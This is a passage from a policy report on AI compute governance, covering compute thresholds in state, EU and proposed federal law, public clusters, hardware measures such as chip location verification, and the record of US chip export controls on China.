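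A small amount of compute can also undo a large developer's precautions. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. They accept that compute rules cannot cover this kind of work and that other policies must. They still defend thresholds because the newest and most capable general models will continue to need the most compute, so regulators can use a threshold to identify the developers most likely to produce capabilities that nobody has seen before.

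In a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broader objection that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be a good guide. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower role for thresholds, using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination and letting the results decide what the developer must do. The EU's approach is closer to this than California's, because the Commission can correct the filter when it wrongly includes a model or misses one. A regulator without that power has to wait for lawmakers to notice what the threshold has missed.

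#### Heavy inference

Training thresholds exclude the compute that a developer uses to run a finished model. Two companies with the same model have the same training total even if one runs ten copies and the other runs a million. Using more compute to run a model can also improve its answers, so a model just below the threshold may outperform one just above it.

Sastry and colleagues expected most AI compute to go to inference and thought large-scale inference would be visible in the same way as large-scale training. But a regulator would need a separate measure for inference, such as the total capacity a company operates. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, but only for models that passed the training threshold.

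#### Training at many sites

A developer could also divide a run among several data centres, which would make an undeclared run harder to find. This would not change the developer's legal position, because the thresholds apply to the total number of operations, wherever they take place.

How hard a training run is to hide depends on its size. Epoch AI's proposed 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites would still need more than 800 megawatts at each, which nobody could hide. But a developer could reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with 1,000 H100s in about 290 days. The chips would need around two megawatts in total, or 0.2 megawatts at each of ten sites, which would not stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. The paper's claim about detectability is therefore sound for a frontier run on a normal schedule, but it is weak when a developer near the EU threshold is willing to take longer.

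#### Who checks, and what they learn

California relies on developers to count their own computing operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have placed duties on the companies that supply compute, while SB 53 and New York's law bind only model developers. California's annual review must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered by the law.

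Biden's order would have given the US government an independent check. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Owners of clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Reports from cloud companies raise privacy concerns because they reveal what customers are doing. They could also expose trade secrets, such as how much compute a rival would need to match a model, and a government database of these reports would be an obvious target for spies. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting only what cloud companies already record for billing, such as the number and type of chips and how they are connected. They also hope that chips will eventually be able to keep encrypted logs and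 prove that a run complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it, but that technology is still at an early stage.

Monitoring compute poses little threat to personal privacy at the present thresholds, since no private individual rents $140 million of compute. The threat would grow if governments lowered the thresholds to include small models, because they would then be watching far more people. A threshold that covered AlphaFold 2, for example, would also cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

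### What the bills before Congress would add

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in how they use compute.

The FRONTIER Act applies the threshold approach nationally. The version introduced in July, which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications. Every developer above that line must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Spending and revenue then determine further duties:

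- Large developers, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, must publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits.
- Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, must also retain a licensed outside body to assess their risks continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, supports applying the basic duties regardless of revenue. An earlier draft of the bill relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no customers could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government.

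The July bill lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the rules focused on the leading developers as training runs grow, but the regulator could not respond if smaller models became dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its main point of control is the release rather than the purchase of chips.

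The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on compute. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of these inputs to limit. A threshold only identifies a company for scrutiny, whereas such a limit could stop it from using chips it already owns. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the power needed for a frontier run kept growing at its recent rate, it would almost triple in that time.

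### Steering access

The second use is allocation, or deciding who gets compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that markets supply too little of some useful work, such as public-health research and defences against AI-assisted attacks. A government could give compute to those projects so that defences are ready before the threats emerge. They also suggest reserving some capacity for poorer countries, which have few data centres.

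SB 53 includes a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute. A group of 14 people from universities, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field must design it and submit a report by 1 January 2027. The report must estimate the cost, survey the computing already available and propose how to choose users and projects. The state would own the platform, preferably locate it within the University of California, and employ people to help researchers use it. The work cannot begin until the legislature funds it.

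Once a cluster exists, allocating its time is much like awarding research grants. Teams apply for chip-hours, reviewers rank the proposals, and the operator assigns time to the winners and withdraws it from anyone who breaks the conditions. Assigning and withdrawing compute is easier than doing the same with cash, because the operator can see how much each team uses and teams cannot divert the chips to another purpose. But many economists prefer cash because it lets recipients buy what they need most, and chip-hours are of little use to a team without skilled engineers.

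Public clusters of a realistic size would support serious safety research on smaller models, but not a public rival to the largest laboratories. A thousand H100s cost about $17.5 million a year at $2 an hour each, and can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, roughly an eighth of the compute used in a frontier training run. Matching even 1 per cent of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost around $300 million a year.

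Sastry and colleagues also discuss using allocation to control the pace of AI. A production quota on AI chips would be simple, but it would raise prices and hurt users who already struggle to pay. They explore a "compute reserve" as an alternative, in which one or more governments buy most of the best chips at market prices and release them gradually. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast, the reserve might fill only half of each order from the past six months and keep the remaining chips, perhaps renting them out for less risky work.

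Whoever ran the reserve would have enormous power over companies and countries that needed its chips. Officials could favour friends, and large companies could lobby them to withhold chips from smaller rivals. The paper acknowledges that societies rarely trust officials to decide how fast a whole technical field advances. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard see this centralisation as a danger in itself. Their objection applies fully to a reserve that became the main route to advanced chips, but much less to CalCompute, which would add a source of compute without taking any away.

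### Enforcing rules

A government can also use compute to enforce its rules. Without any new technology, cloud companies could refuse large jobs to customers who have not passed a safety audit. Other proposals would build the rules into the hardware. For example, chips could be designed to communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could link thousands of them for a large training run.

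Location verification is a less intrusive hardware measure. It checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is, which would help a government enforce export controls and keep a chip register accurate. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip and records the location that the buyer declares.
2. A trusted server near that location sends the chip a random number.
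3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it at once. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents it from preparing an answer in advance.
4. The server times the exchange and calculates how far away the chip could be.

maximum distance = speed of light × response time / 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal must travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of response time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a server there gets the chip's reply in four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip seem near.

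This is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a two-millisecond reply there would not prove which country the chip was in. A skilled attacker might also extract the key and put it in a cheap computer in Singapore that replies in place of a chip somewhere else. Even when a chip is where it should be, someone who shouldn't have access to it may be renting it from abroad, so location checks have to work alongside rules on remote access.

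The simplest way to defeat location checks is to disconnect the chip from the internet. If a chip stops reporting, investigators can't tell where it has gone, but they can work out which buyer to visit, which would be considerably better than inspecting data centres at random. Nvidia announced optional location software for its customers in December 2025, starting with Blackwell chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

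A government could require chips to carry a licence that expires, which would give their owners a reason to stay in contact with the regulator. Sastry and colleagues describe a small processor on the chip that holds a digital certificate, which the regulator periodically renews. Without a valid certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. The paper calls such mechanisms highly speculative because nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a determined attack.

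A licence of this kind would also let whoever controls it switch off other people's data centres. Hackers might gain that control, and a government might use it in a trade dispute. Buyers already worry about this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. Such suspicions give foreign customers a reason to look for chips from another country, which would weaken the concentrated supply chain that the whole approach depends on.

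Sharing the switch among several parties would make abuse by any one of them harder. Sastry and colleagues compare this to nuclear weapons that need codes from more than one person. A large training run could start only after, say, a regulator, an auditor and an international body had all approved it with digital signatures. But each of them could block any run for its own reasons. They would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, which would again create a risk of leaks.

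The paper therefore recommends that governments limit compute controls by leaving small-scale computing alone, using advance restrictions only for harms too large to compensate afterwards, reviewing the rules at least once a year and letting courts hear appeals. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put similar safeguards into law. An emergency order against a model would expire after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and the government would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A chip with an expiring licence, by contrast, stops working unless the government acts to keep it running.

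## US chip export controls on China: how they work and what they have done

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines and memory needed to make them. No government has made a larger attempt to use chips as leverage over another country's AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

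### What needs a licence

A company that wants to sell a controlled product to China must first apply to BIS for a licence. BIS may review applications case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses nearly all of them. It can therefore change the policy a great deal without changing the list of controlled products.

For chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP):

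TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. TPP therefore doesn't depend much on which number format the manufacturer advertises.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
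| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | Restricted |

Most of these chips never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on American equipment. Every leading chip factory depends on such equipment, so a Chinese company that designs its own AI processor and orders it from TSMC faces the same restrictions as one that orders from Nvidia. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it would struggle to operate without American tools and customers.

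Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equivalents, so the 2022 rules also restricted the tools for making advanced logic and memory chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The Netherlands and Japan, where the other leading toolmakers are based, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised control list entries in that rule, covering memory, tools, and related software and technology. The rule also extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made tools, so that toolmakers could not avoid the controls just by manufacturing abroad.

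### From the H800 to the H200

The original chip rule restricted only processors that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to other chips and sold the modified version to China as the H800. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did many slower ones. To stop designers from dividing a powerful processor into several smaller ones, BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new limits (2,400), and a density of about 2.9, below another (3.2).

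The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, moving 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. This makes it poor for training but quite good for inference, where speed is often limited by how fast memory can supply data to the processor. TPP is therefore an incomplete measure of a chip's value to an AI company, especially now that reasoning models and agents use so much inference.

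US policy reversed several times over the next two years. Besides controlling model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided chip buyers into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, countries under US arms embargoes were excluded, and most others faced limits. The standard limit per country through 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security also offered exceptions for buyers who raised no security or foreign-policy concern.

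In April 2025, a month before it dropped that rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China itself by requiring a licence for H20 exports. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

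In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, which admits the H200 but not the Blackwell generation. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, set out the main conditions:

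- Sales must not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users.
- The seller must identify who will use the chips, including remote users, and restrict resale.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

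The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips go through an American laboratory first, and the government can charge a tariff when they enter the country for testing.

BIS can check the first two conditions against Nvidia's order book. The third depends on what happens inside China, where American inspectors have little access and a buyer can pass chips to someone else. Tang and Tran consider this condition the hardest to enforce.

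In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The controls apply based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. But the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from somebody else.

### Why renting abroad was legal

Export law traditionally deals with things that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre outside China could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that could not legally be shipped to them.

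Such rentals grew fastest in Malaysia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that Washington chose most of this arrangement, and for good reasons, because it kept Chinese laboratories dependent on American chips and kept the chips in a third country where a supplier could cut customers off. Defenders of strict controls thought the arrangement gave away what mattered, access to computing power, since a laboratory can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns.

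### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended that arrangement. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Under export law, a supplier that is aware this is very likely counts as knowing it, so it cannot avoid the rule by not asking. BIS will consider applications case by case.

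"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

By the same measure, the limit is about 300 GB200s, or just over four racks.

This is a low threshold for frontier AI. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than a decade. The cluster that DeepSeek used for V3 had a combined TPP of 32 million, almost three times the threshold. But 760 H100s could still perform the computation needed to train V3 in four or five months, for roughly $5 million in rental costs, and they would support a lot of smaller-scale research.

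#### Splitting the work

Customers could evade such a limit by renting a little at many sites. Tang and Tran's working group had warned that if a customer can divide a job among ten clusters, a regulator may have to set its threshold ten times lower, which would mean watching many more ordinary customers. BIS instead adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as one.

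That definition should catch most attempts to split a training run, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but it is less likely to catch inference. Ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each could all run copies of the same finished model without the copies needing to communicate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a prediction by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models overseas. The rule's counting method would encourage this. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the method before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

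The rule also covers a later change of use. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips for local customers and then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, it needs a licence at that point, even though the original purchase was legal. The rule also applies to chips built into a foreign product, such as a server. American rules usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

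#### Shopping and social media

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see, because BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption could be large, since Meta uses about half of its AI chips for this kind of work and Chinese technology companies have similar businesses. The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running, and billing records do not usually show this.

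#### Five more countries

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

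The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage. Amazon can keep equipping a data centre in Singapore, while a Singaporean competitor must wait for US approval. The exemption also moves more of the region's computing to owners that the US government can command directly. A country that tolerates evasion risks facing import restrictions and tighter licensing itself.

#### The deadline and what remains of the old rules

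Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could have to defend its use of chips it installed years ago.

The rule formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also makes it harder for factories and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI processor. Chips can end up with a company other than the one that ordered them, as when chips TSMC made for Sophgo ended up in a Huawei product.

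#### The politics

The rule came out during an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and the board reinstated him on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

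BIS, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. That suggests disagreement inside the government about how strict the controls should be, and another reversal is possible.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step that would help protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

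#### What it leaves open

Chinese companies can still use chips in American data centres because export rules do not easily reach chips that stay in the country. They may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control authority to cloud services and could give BIS a basis for restricting this remote use.

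The first effects appeared before the deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $2 an hour per chip, that amount would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. Some of this business may be on hold only until companies find out which licences they can get.

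### How many chips China has obtained

Chinese companies have obtained advanced computing by buying it legally, smuggling it and renting it abroad. No single estimate covers all three.

| Measure | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips | About 1 million H100e, just over 5% of the world total | Epoch AI's model of chip sales |
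| Nvidia chips smuggled in 2024 | A little over 100,000 | An estimate for one year |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China by November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis's tracking of production and shipments |
| H200s that the January 2026 policy would allow | Just under 1 million | Estimate of the ceiling on sales, from Tang and Tran |
| Chips rented abroad | No reliable total | Press investigations and cancelled contracts |

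The two smuggling figures are far apart, though some of the gap may be real growth because they cover different periods. Assuming 1.5 gigawatts is the capacity of whole sites, Epoch AI's power figures imply about 740,000 H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.3 million if they are all GB200s. Either total could nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Even the total for a single year is very uncertain, with a 2025 study for the think tank CNAS putting the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

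SemiAnalysis tracks chips from the factory onwards and finds that manufacturers ship more than the data centres outside China appear to contain. Its database is private, but Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures can differ because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

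Nanos and colleagues think much of that gap consists of AI servers, though most of it could in principle be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. They base this on price, because the servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive. They value the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

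At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. If each holds eight chips, that is 220,000 chips, which would need between 0.4 and 0.7 gigawatts. The public evidence therefore supports the claim of large-scale smuggling but accounts for less than half of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and on its belief that the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States. SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors, who cannot easily check it. Some AI servers in the trade figures may also have been legal, because they held permitted chips or because BIS had licensed them.

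#### Legal sales that Beijing limited

Legal purchases were larger in the early years. The 1.5 gigawatt figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) excludes the chips Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits, such as the H800 and H20. Those chips make up much of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate.

The H200 could have added far more. A million of them would equal the legal stock at the end of 2025 and, according to Tang and Tran, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But a US licence only permits a sale. Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a fixed ratio, and warned companies against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. The million is therefore the most the policy allowed and is little guide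 to how many arrived.

### What Chinese laboratories say

Executives at several Chinese laboratories have said they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

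Some of these executives were asking Beijing to let them import more chips, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But companies do not usually say publicly that their products are worse than their competitors'. Their conduct also suggests the shortage was real, because companies with enough domestic chips would have had little reason to pay smugglers or rent whole data centres in Malaysia.

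### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best Chinese models in late 2026 trail the best American ones by months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and, according to Bloomberg, claimed that the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI. That claim is harder for outsiders to check because Alibaba kept the weights private.

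Huang put the delay at six months in December 2025, and Mahmood put it at an average of three months for models with downloadable weights. Both figures compare released models, but American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap in what each side can build is probably larger.

A rough calculation shows how much of a delay to expect from a shortage of compute alone. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If better methods add between 2.8-fold (the historical estimate) and tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess), effective compute grows between 11-fold and 40-fold. A laboratory that uses the same methods on a tenth of the leader's compute is then behind by the time the leader's effective compute takes to grow tenfold:

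delay in years = log 10 ÷ log (annual growth)

This gives 11 months at the slower rate and 7.5 at the faster one, both longer than the reported gap of three to six months. Chinese laboratories may have had more than a tenth of the leaders' training compute, thanks to smuggled and rented chips. They may also have found more efficient methods, or learned from American models through distillation. Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers know what the tests measure.

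The performance gap between US and Chinese models also doesn't measure the capacity to deploy them. A laboratory can use its chips to train one excellent model and then have too few to serve it to many customers. If inference continues to take a growing share of AI computing, a chip shortage could cause usage limits and slow replies long before it affects test scores.

### Have the controls slowed China or helped it become independent?

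Supporters of the controls can point to China's shortage of computing power. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of all the AI computing sold by the end of 2025, they would have owned about 4 million H100e instead of 1 million. This probably overstates the controls' effect, because American hyperscalers have increased their spending faster than almost anyone else and China's share would have fallen anyway. But even with the higher smuggling figure included, China has less computing power than it would probably have bought in an open market. The controls on tools and memory add to the shortage, since Huawei and SMIC cannot yet make enough chips to fill the gap.

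Critics say the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have ignored. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Each Chinese laboratory that rewrites its software for Huawei's processors makes Nvidia's CUDA platform less necessary, and Huawei's chip sales give it money and experience for its next design. China's toolmakers and memory companies have also grown quickly under the restrictions. Patel and colleagues support some controls but argue that badly designed ones damage American interests.

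The controls have cost Nvidia sales, but less than its market share in China suggests. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, 13 per cent of its revenue. Since then, shortages of memory and packaging have limited how many AI chips the industry can make, so Nvidia could sell most of the chips China did not buy to other customers. The $4.5 billion charge for the H20 was a clear loss because Nvidia had designed that chip for China. Nvidia also earned money from the smuggled chips when it first sold them. If the shortage ends, losing the Chinese market will cost Nvidia more.

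The case for selling more chips to keep China dependent looks weaker after 2026. When Washington reopened H200 sales, Beijing limited imports and continued to promote domestic chips. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales ease Chinese laboratories' current shortage without changing the country's plan to replace American technology. That plan is older than the controls, as China set up its first large national chip fund in 2014. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought private companies into it, but removing them would probably not end it.

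The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different periods. A laboratory that cannot get chips this year is slower this year, even if Huawei can supply it in 2030. Tang and Tran add that each new condition on American chips gives buyers another reason to switch to other suppliers, which may shorten the time during which Washington has leverage. A delay of several months is more likely to seem worth these long-term risks to someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years than to someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

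### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have fared without them. The United States and China also differ in investment, talent, electricity and regulation, any of which could account for part of the gap between their models. Beijing's own import limits have also reduced China's supply of American chips, so a count of chips alone cannot separate the effects of the two governments' policies.

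The controls take effect slowly and unevenly. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its success in early 2025 was poor evidence that the later rules had failed. Companies also stockpiled chips before each restriction, which made the next year's shortage look milder. The shortage may also have pushed Chinese laboratories to use compute more efficiently. If so, comparing models shows only the net effect of the slowdown and the better methods.

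Washington has also never kept one policy for long. Within a year it banned the H20, allowed it, and then offered the H200. For most of the period, Chinese laboratories could also rent better chips in Malaysia. The record up to November 2026 is therefore a test of controls with large gaps. The February 2027 deadline may provide better evidence, because it should cut off a large supply on a known date. If the rented chips mattered, Chinese laboratories should ration access, raise prices or delay new models in the following months, unless they find the same capacity in American data centres or through smugglers.

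## Does compute meet the tests for a strategic resource?

The case for controlling chips assumes that compute is strategic, but governments have applied that word to almost any industry they wanted to protect. The claim needs a definition that compute could fail. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, provide one. They call an asset strategic if it has important effects that companies and individual military services will not handle well by themselves, and if those effects favour one country over its rivals. They write this as a product:

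strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

An asset that scores zero on any factor is not strategic, however well it does on the other two.

A resource is important if it is economically or militarily useful. A new brewing method may be hard for competitors to copy, but leading the world in beer gives a country little power.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Infantry units need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so an army can manage its own supply without the head of government having to think about it.

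Nationalization here means the degree to which the effects stay in one country, not state ownership. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building together, is too big for any company to attempt, but its results will spread to all the members and give none of them an edge.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality:

- Cumulative: early leaders build up advantages that newcomers struggle to match. Chinese companies still trailed in aircraft engines in 2020 despite years of state support.
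- Infrastructure: the benefits spread to people who did not pay for them. Railways let American manufacturers sell to distant customers and workers move to better jobs.
- Dependency: there are few suppliers and no good substitute. In the First World War, Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives.

### Code, chips and power on this test

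Ding and Dafoe find all three kinds of externality in chips. For the other ratings below, this report applies their definitions to the evidence about laboratories and grids.

| | Importance | Externality | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | High | Large: other developers benefit from a method without paying for it | Low for published methods, higher for unwritten know-how and well-guarded weights |
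| Chips | High | Large, and of all three kinds | High, though the United States shares the advantage with its partners |
| Power | High | Moderate: a new line serves many users besides the data centre | High, because a grid stays where it is |

Code does worst on nationalization, since a published method helps every country that has the chips to use it. Unwritten skill may be an exception. Ding and Dafoe cite research on stealth fighters which found that much of the necessary knowledge belongs to whole organisations, so a rival could not get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Large training runs may depend on such knowledge. But the best Chinese models trail by months, which suggests that any knowledge they lack does not create a lead of decades.

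Chips pass because companies handle the risk to the country badly. Each buyer goes to TSMC because it makes the best chips, and no buyer can do much alone about the damage that a blockade of Taiwan would do to all of them. Similarly, Nvidia keeps the revenue from a sale to China, while any military harm falls on the public. Companies do not neglect chips themselves. One study that Ding and Dafoe cite even found that chip firms capture most of the benefit of their own research, which weakens the case for subsidising it.

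The paper lists electricity from 1890 to 1920 as an example of infrastructure. A country gains from a strong grid even if it can never use electricity to put pressure on other countries. Electricity can therefore be strategic without giving much leverage abroad, and a government that wants more of it should build power lines and power stations.

The different externalities can also call for opposite policies. Before the 2022 controls, Ding and Dafoe pointed out that chipmaking equipment is also strategic in the cumulative sense, which calls for selling as much of it as possible worldwide. Restricting sales to China exploits its dependence but sends customers to European and Japanese competitors, which could erode the lead that made China dependent. They also warned against adopting an industrial policy just because something is strategic, since lobbying and cost overruns can do more harm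 than the market failure.

### Is compute like oil?

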